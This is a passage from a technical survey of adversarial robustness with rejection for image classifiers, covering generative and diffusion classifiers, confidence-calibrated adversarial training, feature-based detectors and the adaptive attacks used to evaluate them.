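Dividing by $q$ corrects for the choice of favourable codes. Li and colleagues used ten codes for each class and normalised the results to get class probabilities. They tried four generative designs, which differ in how the label, the code and the image depend on one another. In one design, GBZ, the code generates both the label and the image. In another, GBY, the label generates the code, which then generates the image.

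They proposed three rejection tests:

- The input test rejects $x$ if $-\log p(x)$ is too high.
- The joint test rejects $x$ if $-\log p(x, \hat y)$ is too high for the predicted class $\hat y$.
- The divergence test compares the class probabilities for $x$ with the average class probabilities of training images from the predicted class, and rejects $x$ if the difference is too large. The usual measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

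Each threshold is the mean of the score on the training data plus $\alpha$ standard deviations. The joint and divergence tests have a separate threshold for each class. In the experiments, Li and colleagues set the thresholds so that each test flagged 5% of the clean training images. A system that used all three tests could therefore reject up to 15% of those images. The false rejection rate on new images may differ.

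The joint test is meant to catch an attacked cat that the classifier labels as a dog. A perfect model would give this image a low density as a dog unless the image really was ambiguous, in which case the divergence test should catch it. Because

$$\log p(x, \hat y) = \log p(x) + \log p(\hat y \mid x),$$

the joint test adds a score for the input to a score for the output. However, the two scores have very different ranges. With ten classes, the predicted class has a probability of at least 0.1, so the second term is never below −2.3, while the first can differ by hundreds between ordinary images. Apart from its separate thresholds for each class, the joint test is almost the same as the input test.

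Li and colleagues tested their classifiers on MNIST digits and on the aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. They chose this two-class task partly because two of their four generative designs labelled fewer than half of the test images correctly on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. On aeroplanes and frogs, the four designs got 89% to 92% of clean images right, compared with 97% for a dropout network. The table gives results under projected gradient descent when the attacker knew the classifier but not the tests. Detection rates are the percentage of successful attacks that the tests caught.

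| Design and dataset | Budget $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy under attack | Input test | Joint test | Divergence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBZ, MNIST | 0.2 | 57.4% | 50.3% | 66.3% | 91.5% |
| GBY, MNIST | 0.2 | 35.9% | 76.1% | 79.3% | 92.1% |
| GBZ, aeroplanes and frogs | 0.1 | 67.4% | 14.3% | 17.0% | 37.1% |
| GBY, aeroplanes and frogs | 0.1 | 25.7% | 11.6% | 12.2% | 39.1% |

The dropout network's accuracy under the same attacks was 12.0% on MNIST and 1.0% on the aeroplane and frog photographs, so the generative classifiers were harder to fool even without a rejection test. The tests also did well on MNIST, where the joint test caught more than 91% of successful attacks on every generative design when the budget rose to 0.3. On the photographs, the input and joint tests caught few of the successful attacks at a budget of 0.1, even though that budget allows a clearly visible change of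 about 25 brightness levels out of 255.

The divergence test was most useful against Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ attack on MNIST. At one setting of that attack, the joint test caught only 22% to 34% of successful attacks, depending on the design, while the divergence test caught 91% to 96%. Many of the altered digits had become ambiguous, such as a 4 turning into a 9. But Li and colleagues had set the confidence margin $\kappa$ to zero, so the attack stopped pushing the wrong class higher once it drew level with the right one. A larger margin would presumably make the class probabilities look normal again.

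### Attacking the classifier and the tests together

In an appendix, Li and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the system. The attack looks for a change $\eta$ within the budget that minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(y \mid x+\eta) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; \Phi(x+\eta) - \delta\big),$$

where $y$ is the true label, $p_k$ is the classifier's output for the $k$-th set of codes, $\Phi$ is the score used by the rejection test, and $\delta$ is its threshold. Raising $\lambda$ makes the attacker put more effort into passing the test. The table gives results for GBZ on MNIST against the joint test, at a budget of 0.2. The last column multiplies the share of wrong labels by the share of them that the test missed.

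| $\lambda$ | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks detected | Wrong labels accepted, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

Li and colleagues concluded that the attacker could not break the classifier and the detector together, because avoiding detection also reduced the number of wrong labels. But an attacker who sets $\lambda = 1$ gets the system to accept a wrong label on about 22% of images. (The published figures for GBY at this setting are identical, which may be a misprint.) Trying several values of $\lambda$ on each image would work at least as well. The joint test still helped substantially, since without it the system would have given wrong answers on 64.5% of images at $\lambda = 0$.

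The joint test did not help on images of aeroplanes and frogs. At a budget of 0.1, the attack reduced accuracy to about 60% for GBZ and about 30% for GBY, and the test's detection rates were only about 6% and 1%. The GBY system therefore accepted wrong labels on roughly 69% of images. The test flagged 5% of clean training images, so by that measure the attacked images looked more typical to GBY than real ones.

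Changing $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10,000 made almost no difference to these results. Li and colleagues suspected that the attack found the same region every time, one where the model gives a high density although no real images lie there. They blamed the decoder, which compares images by squared error in each pixel, a poor guide to whether a photograph looks realistic.

They then trained generative classifiers on features from the middle of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network instead of on pixels. This let them use all ten classes, with a clean accuracy of around 90%, and the joint test detected attacks much better. The attacks in this experiment were not designed to evade the tests, so it is not known whether the improvement would hold against an adaptive attack. An adaptive attack had already defeated Feinman's density score, which also used a network's features.

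### How a good density model can be fooled

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) proved in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* that even a nearly perfect density model can fail, although Deep Bayes might have failed on photographs only because its density model was poor. Their counterexample uses two equally common classes of points in a high-dimensional space, and the numbers here illustrate it for 200 dimensions.

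Almost all the points of class 0 lie in a shell at distances between 1 and 1.1 from the centre, but one in 10,000 lies inside the ball of radius 1. Almost all the points of class 1 lie at distances between 2 and 3, but one in a million lies inside the same ball. The model describes class 1 perfectly but spreads the points of class 0 evenly over the ball of radius 1.1. This error is tiny, because in 200 dimensions the ball of radius 1 fills only about five billionths of the ball of radius 1.1. The KL divergence between the model and the truth is below 0.002 in either direction.

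Inside the inner ball, however, the model gives the wrong class with high confidence. Class 0 is really a hundred times as common there as class 1, so the true probability of class 0 is 99%. Under the model, only five in a billion class 0 points fall there, compared with one in a million class 1 points, so it gives class 1 a probability of 99.5%. An attacker can cause this error by moving almost any class 0 point inwards by about 0.1 or less, which makes nearly half of all the data vulnerable. The model's density rises about 190-fold along the way, so a test that rejects low densities will not catch the attack.

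The argument rules out a general guarantee, but it relies on an artificial example and assumes that the test rejects only low densities. Real points almost never lie in the inner ball, so an upper limit on density would catch every one of these attacks while rejecting almost no real points. Earlier work had found that density models sometimes give outliers high densities, so Li and colleagues had suggested an upper limit, but they did not test it.

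Fetaya and colleagues also explained why the label has so little influence on the density. Training a generative classifier usually means maximising the likelihood of images with their labels, and the loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}[-\log p(x)] + \mathbb{E}[-\log p(y \mid x)]$$

The training objective depends little on whether the model gets the label right. With ten equally common classes, ignoring the labels adds only $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, to the loss, while the image itself contributes more than 10,000 bits on CIFAR-10. Fetaya and colleagues used a flow model, which computes the exact likelihood by turning an image into numbers with a simple distribution through a series of reversible steps. When trained for likelihood alone, it labelled 56.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Giving more weight to the part of the loss that depends on the label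 raised this to 83.2% but slightly worsened the likelihood.

The joint test has the same imbalance. If the log-likelihood of the true class is about 14 higher than that of every other class, its probability is 99.999%. But image log-likelihoods are in the thousands and vary between images by much more than 14. Fetaya and colleagues paired each test image with its true label and with the most probable wrong one. The likelihood changed much less than it normally varies between images, so the wrongly labelled images were not outliers.

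They then attacked the flow models combined with a likelihood threshold. Carlini and Wagner's attack, with an extra term for the threshold, produced undetected wrong labels within the distance limits on only 14% to 17% of MNIST images and 3% to 6% of CIFAR-10 images. The boundary attack, which uses only the system's final decisions, starts from a real image of the class that the attacker wants and moves step by step towards the image under attack, staying where the system accepts the wrong label. It failed on every MNIST image but succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image within an $L_2$ distance of only 0.13, even though the CIFAR-10 threshold already rejected 21.4% of clean test images.

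Li and colleagues had also tried attacks that do not use the classifier's own gradients and found them weaker than projected gradient descent. They took this as a sign that their classifiers were truly robust, but they did not try the boundary attack.

To find out why the datasets differed, Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of images from different classes in varying proportions. On MNIST, the likelihood fell sharply between the two digits, and every blend passed the threshold for only 0.5% of pairs. A boundary attack that starts from another digit would have to cross this region of low likelihood. On CIFAR-10, every blend of all 1,179 pairs passed. The blends were on average slightly more likely than the real photographs, even though a half-and-half mixture of a cat and a truck looks like neither. An upper limit on likelihood would not help much, because the difference is so small.

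A further experiment suggests that the problem comes from the amount of image detail unrelated to the class. Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy stayed at 98%, but blends of two images passed as easily as on CIFAR-10. The backgrounds now made up most of what the model had to represent. A better classifier alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, although a better density model might.

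### From energy-based models to diffusion models

Schott and colleagues developed another early generative classifier, analysis by synthesis, at about the same time as Deep Bayes. It also modelled each class of digit with a variational autoencoder, but it searched much more extensively for codes that could explain the image. According to Li and colleagues, the search used thousands of random codes and tens of optimisation steps for each image and class. Fetaya and colleagues accepted that it showed generative classifiers can be very robust in practice, but only on MNIST.

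Joint energy-based models, which Grathwohl and colleagues introduced in 2019, get a density from the logits of an ordinary classifier:

$$p(x, y) = \frac{e^{Z_y(x)}}{c}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{1}{c}\sum_y e^{Z_y(x)}$$

The constant $c$ is the same for every image, so the system does not need it to classify images or compare their densities. Adding 10 to all of an image's logits leaves the class probabilities unchanged but multiplies $p(x)$ by $e^{10}$. Ordinary training does not constrain the overall level of the logits. A joint energy-based model also trains this level, by maximising $\log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$. The second term takes a lot of computation because every update requires fresh samples from the model, which take about 20 noisy steps to produce. According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), researchers have reported that this training improves robustness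 and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, but they have tested it almost entirely on images.

The most recent generative classifiers use diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes an image with random noise $\epsilon$ of strength $t$ to give a noisy image $x_t$, and the network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise from $x_t$ and the class $y$. Its average error gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

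$$\log p(x \mid y) \;\ge\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon, t}\Big[w_t\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) - \epsilon\big\|_2^2\Big] + C$$

The weights $w_t$ set the importance of each noise level, and $C$ is a small constant. The network should predict the noise most accurately when it is given the correct class. To classify an image, the system adds noise several times, measures the network's prediction error for each class and picks the class with the lowest error (*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, 2025).

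Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, tested how well this resists attack. Their full system, the Robust Diffusion Classifier, first tries to repair the image by moving each pixel up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. These changes are chosen to reduce the noise-prediction error computed without a class label, which should raise $p(x)$. The system then classifies the result. It therefore uses the density to correct suspicious images and never rejects any. The table gives accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images. The adversarially trained network had learned from attacks under the $L_\infty$ distance. The spatial attack slightly warps the image.

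| System | Clean images | $L_\infty$ attack, 8/255 | $L_2$ attack, 0.5 | Spatial attack | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| Joint energy-based model | 92.9% | 8.2% | 26.4% | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Diffusion classifier without repair | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 93.6% | 9.76 |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% | 1.43 |

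The main advantage is against kinds of attack the defender did not expect. The adversarially trained network trails by only about five points under the $L_\infty$ attack but fails almost completely under the spatial one. The full system is faster than the plain diffusion classifier because Chen and colleagues changed the network to predict the noise for all ten classes in one pass. It is still more than a hundred times slower than an ordinary classifier.

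Using a diffusion model does not guarantee robustness. Two earlier classifiers that also used diffusion-type models to learn densities scored 0% under every attack. When Chen and colleagues trained their own one-pass network to predict the labels instead of the noise, it scored 82.5% on clean images and 0% under attack. The robustness seems to come from having to model the whole image, the same requirement that made it hard for Fetaya's models to classify well.

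Chen and colleagues also calculated that a theoretically optimal diffusion model would give a classifier with 100% accuracy under attack. But this model fits both the training and test images, so it works much like comparing an input with stored copies of the right answers. The result is therefore little evidence of what a trained network could achieve.

### How far to trust the diffusion results

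The 75.7% comes from Chen and colleagues' own attacks, and it is open to some doubt because the main attack used approximate gradients. Exact gradients through all five repair steps would have needed too much memory, so the attack computed gradients as if the repair left the image unchanged. With one repair step, exact gradients fit in memory and gave almost the same result as the approximation, 69.5% compared with 69.9%. Chen and colleagues also tried an attack that looks for images with a high density as well as a wrong label, and it was no more effective.

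Randomness is a bigger reason for caution, because it can hide weaknesses from an attacker who follows gradients. The repair picks a noise level at random at each step. With the repair in front of an ordinary classifier, Chen and colleagues measured 71.7% accuracy under attack, but only 2.3% after they removed much of the randomness by averaging over all noise levels. With a diffusion classifier, the same change reduced accuracy only from 80.1% to 73.2%, so most of the full system's robustness does not depend on this source of randomness.

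A related defence, diffusion purification, adds noise to an image and then removes it before passing the result to an ordinary classifier. Its published accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 71.3%, which Chen and colleagues reduced to 44.5% with exact gradients and better settings. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a similar estimate of 45.8%. Purification still depends on an ordinary classifier, so these results do not carry over directly to diffusion classifiers, but they are a good reason to test diffusion classifiers with independent attacks.

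A mathematical guarantee would not depend on any particular attack. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, proved a limit on how fast a diffusion classifier's output can change as the image changes. For the plain classifier, this guarantees that the label will stay the same only within an $L_2$ distance that averages 0.156 and never exceeds 0.39. They obtained stronger guarantees with randomised smoothing, which classifies thousands of noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. For 82.2% of 512 CIFAR-10 images, they could certify that the label was right and that no change with an $L_2$ length of up to 0.25 would alter it. For lengths up to 0.5, the share was 70.7%. By comparison, changing every pixel value by 8 brightness levels gives a length of 1.74. Certifying one image took between 100 million and a billion runs of the network, by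 their count.

The compute that diffusion classifiers require helps explain why they have not replaced adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) notes that the competitive entries on RobustBench, the standard ranking of robust classifiers, still rely on adversarial training. It uses diffusion models only to improve that training, so the final classifier runs at normal speed. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) attaches a small classifier to a diffusion model's internal features. This also takes less compute than testing every class, but the resulting classifier is less robust than an adversarially trained network.

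In principle, a diffusion classifier could also reject images with a low $p(x)$, as Deep Bayes did. Chen and colleagues found that its density could distinguish normal CIFAR-10 images from ones with blur or random noise, but had difficulty with artificial fog and frost. Detecting such damage is much easier than detecting an attacker who is trying to raise the density.

Some evidence of how such a test would fare under attack comes from a different task, detecting AI-generated images. Several detectors pass an image through a diffusion model and measure how well the model reconstructs it. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) attacked three of them with full knowledge of how they worked, using images from four generators. All three were reliable on unaltered images, but changes of at most 8 brightness levels reduced their accuracy to nearly zero.

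## Training a network to lose confidence under attack

Dropout and the generative classifiers gave uncertainty or density scores that might reveal an attack, but the networks had not been trained to be unsure about attacked images. Stutz and colleagues designed confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) to train this uncertainty. Like adversarial training, CCAT attacks the network at every training step, but it trains the network to give attacked images a confidence so low that a simple threshold will reject them, rather than to label them correctly. After training, the system applies Chow's test with a confidence threshold $\tau$.

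### The training attack and its target label

Half of each training batch is clean images with their usual labels. The other half is attacked images, for which CCAT changes both the attack and the label.

An ordinary attack lowers the probability of the true class, which is not enough to get past a confidence threshold. Suppose there are ten classes and an attack lowers the true class to 0.01 but spreads the rest evenly. Each wrong class then has a probability of 0.11, and the system rejects the image. If the true class instead keeps 0.1 and one wrong class gets 0.9, the loss is smaller (2.3 instead of 4.6), but the image passes any threshold up to 0.9. CCAT therefore trains against an attack that maximises the confidence in any wrong class:

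$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \max_{k \ne y}\; F_k(x+\delta)$$

The target label for the attacked image is a mixture. If $e_y$ is the label that gives the true class a probability of 1, and $u$ is the uniform label that gives each of the $K$ classes $1/K$, the target is

$$\tilde y = \lambda(\delta)\, e_y + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\,u, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \Big(1 - \min\big(1, \tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}.$$

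An unchanged image has $\lambda = 1$ and keeps its true label, while an image changed by the whole budget has $\lambda = 0$ and gets the uniform label. The loss is the cross-entropy $-\sum_k \tilde y_k \log F_k(x+\delta)$, which is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the target $\tilde y$.

The exponent $\rho$ sets how fast the true label fades. Stutz and colleagues used $\rho = 10$, so it fades very fast. At half the budget, $\lambda = 0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$, so with ten classes the target is 0.1009 for the true class and 0.0999 for each of the others. With $\rho = 1$, the target for the true class would be 0.55. The budget in the experiments on colour images was 0.03, or just under 8 brightness levels out of 255. Changing every pixel by one level therefore lowers the target for the true class to about 0.32.

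CCAT's robustness depends almost entirely on rejection, because such a small lead for the true class does not stop an attack from changing the predicted label. When Stutz and colleagues turned off the threshold and attacked a CCAT network on CIFAR-10, its error rate was 95.0%, compared with 61.3% for an adversarially trained network.

### Why low confidence might carry over

Stutz and colleagues suspected that adversarial training fails beyond its budget because it teaches the network to be confident everywhere within it. The network cannot sensibly extend that confidence further out, because it would have to choose a class, and the right class depends on where the image ends up. A uniform prediction, however, makes sense anywhere that is not close to a real image. Because confidence fades quickly, the network's output is also almost flat near the edge of the budget, and nothing in training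 pushes it to become confident again just outside.

Their evidence for this is experimental. They blended a handwritten 2 with a 7 in varying proportions and recorded the class probabilities. For blends between the two digits, the CCAT network's probabilities quickly became nearly uniform, while the adversarially trained network stayed confident and switched abruptly from one label to the other. They also started from random noise and adjusted it to raise the confidence, much as Hein and colleagues had done. CCAT rejected all of these images on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. An ordinary network accepted between 83% and 100% of them at the same false rejection rate. Low confidence still cannot carry over indefinitely, because CCAT uses ReLU networks and Hein and colleagues' theorem applies to them.

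Training for low confidence under attack also avoids a conflict between robustness and accuracy. Suppose the data consist of two points exactly $\varepsilon$ apart that belong to different classes, with 70% of the data at the first point. An attack can move either point onto the other, so adversarial training pushes the network towards both labels at both points. The best it can do is give the more common label everywhere, which is wrong 30% of the time. In CCAT, the network learns the correct label at each point from the clean half of the batch. An attack that moves one point onto the other makes the largest allowed change, so its target is uniform across classes and does not favour the wrong one. Stutz and colleagues proved that the best classifier under CCAT's loss makes no errors in this example. On CIFAR-10, CCAT mislabelled 10.1% of clean images before any rejection, compared with 16.6%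 for adversarial training on the same mixture of clean and attacked images, and 8.3% for ordinary training.

### How Stutz and colleagues tested it

They set $\tau$ for a false rejection rate of at most 1%, using only 1,000 held-out clean images. On SVHN, this gave a threshold of about 0.6. They applied the same rule to the adversarially trained networks.

Their measure, the confidence-thresholded robust error, counts only images that the system accepts. Let $a(x)$ be 1 if the system accepts $x$ and 0 otherwise, and let $w(x)$ be 1 if it accepts $x$ with a wrong label. For test images $x_n$ and their attacked versions $\hat x_n$,

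$$\mathrm{RErr}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_n \max\{w(x_n),\, w(\hat x_n)\}}{\sum_n \max\{a(x_n),\, a(\hat x_n)\}}.$$

Suppose the system rejects 10 of 1,000 images both before and after the attack. It accepts the other 990 when they are clean, but the attack makes it accept a wrong label for 387 of them. The thresholded error is 387/990, or 39.1%. Tramèr's robust error with rejection also counts the 10 rejected clean images as failures, so it is 397/1,000, or 39.7%. The two measures differ more when the system rejects more clean images.

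Stutz and colleagues used seven attacks to test changes limited by the $L_\infty$ distance. Two follow gradients. One raises the ordinary loss for 200 steps from 50 random starting points, and the other raises the confidence in a wrong class for 1,000 steps from 11 starting points. The other five use only the network's outputs, one of which tries 5,000 random changes. For each test image, they kept the adversarial example with the highest confidence from any attack. This is stricter than reporting the single most successful attack, because different attacks may succeed on different images.

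The attack's objective mattered a great deal. On MNIST, the attack on the ordinary loss changed the label of every image, but only 0.2% of the accepted answers were wrong. The attack on confidence raised that share to 7.1%.

The search settings also affected the measured error. The confidence attack takes a step only if it raises the objective, and otherwise tries a smaller step. Without this rule, 300 steps produced an error of 2.6% on SVHN. With the rule and 1,000 steps from the unchanged image, the error was 22.8%. Starting from a random point reduced it to 5.2%, even with 2,000 steps. The settings probably matter because CCAT makes the confidence nearly flat over most of the budget, so the attacker learns little from the gradient. Deep neural rejection had caused the same difficulty.

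CCAT's error on SVHN was 23.6% under the best single attack run and 39.1% when all the attacks were combined. For adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues concluded that CCAT was harder to attack. But the large gap between CCAT's two figures also suggests that the individual searches missed many successful attacks, and that a better search might find more.

### Results on house numbers and small photographs

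Stutz and colleagues also tested two detectors from 2018 that add a rejection test to an ordinary network. The Mahalanobis detector, by Lee and colleagues, measures how far an image's features $\phi(x)$ lie from the nearest class average $\mu_c$:

$$M(x) = \min_c\; (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how features vary within a class. Dividing by it makes a deviation count for more in directions where the features normally vary little.

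The second detector, by Ma and colleagues, uses local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates how many directions the data vary in around the image. If points fill a plane evenly, doubling the radius of a circle gives four times as many neighbours. In three dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball gives eight times as many. The detector estimates the dimension from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

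$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\Big)^{-1}$$

If attacked images lie off the data manifold, as Feinman and colleagues assumed, they should have higher values. Both detectors compute scores at several layers and combine them by logistic regression.

The table gives the thresholded error in per cent, so lower is better. CCAT and adversarial training used only the first attack for training. The $L_1$ distance is the sum of the changes to all the pixel values. The border attack can change the outermost three pixels on each side in any way.

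| Dataset and system | $L_\infty$, 0.03 | $L_\infty$, 0.06 | $L_2$, 2 | $L_1$, 24 | $L_0$, 10 pixels | Border |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, CCAT | 39.1 | 53.1 | 29.0 | 31.7 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 56.0 | 88.4 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 73.6 | 33.6 |
| SVHN, Mahalanobis | 73.0 | 79.5 | 78.1 | 67.5 | 41.5 | 9.9 |
| SVHN, local dimensionality | 91.0 | 93.1 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 41.6 | 89.8 |
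| CIFAR-10, CCAT | 68.4 | 92.4 | 52.2 | 58.8 | 23.0 | 66.1 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 62.7 | 93.7 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 74.4 | 78.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | 94.1 | 95.3 | 90.6 | 97.6 | 49.8 | 70.0 |
| CIFAR-10, local dimensionality | 99.0 | 99.2 | 70.6 | 89.4 | 47.0 | 66.1 |

On SVHN, CCAT did best under every attack. On CIFAR-10, it also did much better than adversarial training against $L_2$, $L_1$ and $L_0$ attacks, although it had not trained on them. But it did worse than adversarial training against the attack that both had trained on, and its error was 92.4% when that attack's budget was doubled. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, had an error of 43.5% on the trained attack, though with a network about ten times as large. Raising the false rejection rate from 1% to 5% lowered CCAT's error only from 68.4% to 66.0%.

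An attacker who can choose among all the unfamiliar attacks succeeds more often than any single column shows. With the worst attack chosen for each image, CCAT had an error of 61.1% on SVHN and 94.8% on CIFAR-10, while adversarial training had an error above 98% on both. Without the doubled $L_\infty$ budget, CCAT's error on CIFAR-10 was 77.6%.

The two detectors did badly despite some advantages. They used a larger network, and Stutz and colleagues fitted the logistic regression separately for each type of distance. The attacks also targeted only the classifier and did not try to lower the detection score, so an adaptive attack would probably do more damage. Both detectors rejected most images made from random noise, which are unlike anything in the training data, accepting between 0% and 8.6% of them depending on the detector and the dataset. However, they accepted most of the attacked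 photographs.

### Stronger attacks on the same defence

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, trained CCAT again with its original settings and attacked it more effectively. (They are a different group from the one behind the Robust Diffusion Classifier.) Their main change was to run a separate attack for each wrong class $j$,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \log F_j(x+\delta),$$

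and keep the result with the highest confidence. With ten classes, this takes nine attacks per image. They ran each for 200 steps from several starting points with three step sizes, and added AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks.

Stutz and colleagues had instead let the target change during the search, so their attack always tried to raise the probability of whichever wrong class was currently most likely. When all the wrong classes have probabilities near 0.1, a slightly higher probability barely indicates which class the attacker can reach. This probably explains much of the improvement.

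The table compares the two tests, again with errors in per cent. Both groups gave adversarial training a confidence threshold too.

| Dataset and budget | CCAT, original test | Adversarial training, original test | CCAT, new test | Adversarial training, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 7.4 | 1.7 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 11.9 | 100.0 | 24.5 | 100.0 |
| SVHN, 0.03 (new test: 8/255) | 39.1 | 56.0 | 54.7 | 53.9 |
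| SVHN, 0.06 (new test: 16/255) | 53.1 | 88.4 | 94.5 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 (new test: 8/255) | 68.4 | 62.7 | 72.3 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.06 (new test: 16/255) | 92.4 | 93.7 | 91.2 | 89.5 |

The tests are not identical. A budget of 8/255 is about 5% larger than 0.03. Chen and colleagues allowed a false rejection rate of 5% on SVHN and CIFAR-10 instead of 1%, which raises the threshold and should let fewer attacks through. They also used Tramèr's robust error with rejection. (Its free rejection of changed images is generous to CCAT, which often rejects images after very small changes.)

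The change of measure does not explain why CCAT fell so far behind on CIFAR-10. CCAT rejected 9.1% of clean images and labelled 93.2% of the rest correctly, so about 15% of images counted as failures before any attack, compared with about 21% for adversarial training. Attacks then succeeded on roughly two thirds of the remaining images for CCAT, but on little more than a third for adversarial training.

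Part of the gap comes from a better version of adversarial training. Chen and colleagues trained only on attacked images and used newer settings, which gave an error of 52.4% on CIFAR-10 without rejection. This was already lower than CCAT's error with its threshold. Adding a threshold to adversarial training lowered its error only slightly, to 50.0%.

The SVHN results are more damaging, because CCAT had looked best on that dataset. At the doubled budget its error rose from 53.1% to 94.5%, and failures on clean images can account for only about 9 points of the total. MNIST was the only dataset where CCAT could still handle larger changes than those in training. Its error there was 24.5%, while adversarial training failed completely.

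Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, had already found signs of the same weakness. They measured accuracy on the accepted answers while rejecting at most 5% of correctly classified images. Under an ordinary 100-step attack on CIFAR-10, CCAT's accuracy was 51.7%. Attacking each wrong class in turn reduced it to 34.2%. The accuracy of TRADES with a confidence threshold fell much less, from 57.6% to 53.7%.

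They also tried an ordinary attack with an $L_2$ budget of about 0.5, a quarter of the budget Stutz and colleagues used. CCAT's accuracy was 67.1%, slightly below the 69.1% for adversarial training with a threshold. CCAT's large advantage under $L_2$ attacks may therefore be limited to large changes. Neither group repeated the $L_1$, $L_0$ or border tests, so it is not known how much of CCAT's advantage there would remain under an attack on each class.

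### Two coupled scores

A confidence threshold cannot detect a wrong answer that the network gives with high confidence. Pang and colleagues pointed out that the probability $F_y(x)$ the network assigns to the true class could. When the network is 95% confident in a label, this probability is 95% if the label is right and at most 5% if it is wrong.

The true-class probability is not enough by itself. Suppose the network correctly labels one image with a confidence of 0.40. It mislabels another, giving the wrong class 0.48 and the true class 0.45. The true class then has a higher probability on the wrong answer than on the right one. But suppose the system first rejects every answer with a confidence of 0.5 or less. For the remaining answers,

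- if the label is right, the true class is the predicted class, so its probability is above 0.5;
- if the label is wrong, the true class has to share what the predicted class leaves over, so its probability is below 0.5.

Together, the two scores therefore separate right from wrong answers perfectly, whether or not an attack caused the error. Pang and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under a ten-step attack. Its accuracy was 53.6% without rejection, 57.2% with a confidence threshold, and 88.8% with a threshold on the true-class probability alone. Each threshold rejected at most 5% of correct answers.

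Nobody knows the true class when the system is in use, so the 88.8% only shows that the true-class probability would be worth estimating.

To estimate it, Pang and colleagues attached a small second network to the classifier's last features. Its output $A(x)$ lies between 0 and 1 and scales down the confidence:

$$R(x) = F_{\hat y}(x)\,A(x)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class. The ideal value is $A^*(x) = F_y(x)/F_{\hat y}(x)$, which makes $R(x)$ equal to the true-class probability. $A^*(x)$ is 1 when the predicted class is right and below 1 when it is wrong. Pang and colleagues trained both networks together on attacked images, whose true labels are known during training.

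They then proved how much accuracy the estimate needs. Suppose $A$ differs from $A^*$ by at most $\xi/2$ on some image, where $\xi$ is less than 1, and the confidence $p$ is above $1/(2-\xi)$. If the label is right, $A^* = 1$, so

$$R \ge p\Big(1-\frac{\xi}{2}\Big) > \frac{1}{2-\xi}\cdot\frac{2-\xi}{2} = \frac12.$$

If the label is wrong, the true class has at most $1-p$, so

$$R \le (1-p) + \frac{p\,\xi}{2} = 1 - p\Big(1-\frac{\xi}{2}\Big) < \frac12.$$

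A threshold of 0.5 on $R$ therefore still separates right from wrong answers, but the confidence test must be stricter. The confidence must exceed 0.53 when $\xi = 0.1$ and 0.67 when $\xi = 0.5$. Always guessing $A = 0.5$ corresponds to $\xi = 1$, which would require a confidence above 1, which no answer can have.

The guarantee is much weaker in practice than it looks. Calculating $\xi$ requires the true label, and without that label there is no way to tell which of the system's answers the guarantee covers. Pang and colleagues found that the guarantee covered only about half of the attacked images in one experiment. Dividing the logits by a number below 1 sharpens the softmax probabilities, which lets more images pass the confidence test but also makes $A$ harder to learn accurately enough.

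More importantly, the theorem assumes that the estimate is accurate on the attacked image, and an attacker can look for images where it is not. The attacker would have to change the true label to fool the exact score, but can fool the estimate by raising both $A$ and the probability of a wrong class. Pang and colleagues argued that learning $A$ could be easier than learning a robust classifier. They calculated that learning it with $\xi = 0.1$ is comparable to a classification problem with 20 classes, so they expected 70% to 90% of CIFAR test images to meet the condition. But this is a rough analogy based on accuracy without attacks. Keeping the estimate accurate for every change within the budget is harder, and they compared that task to training a classifier with certified robustness.

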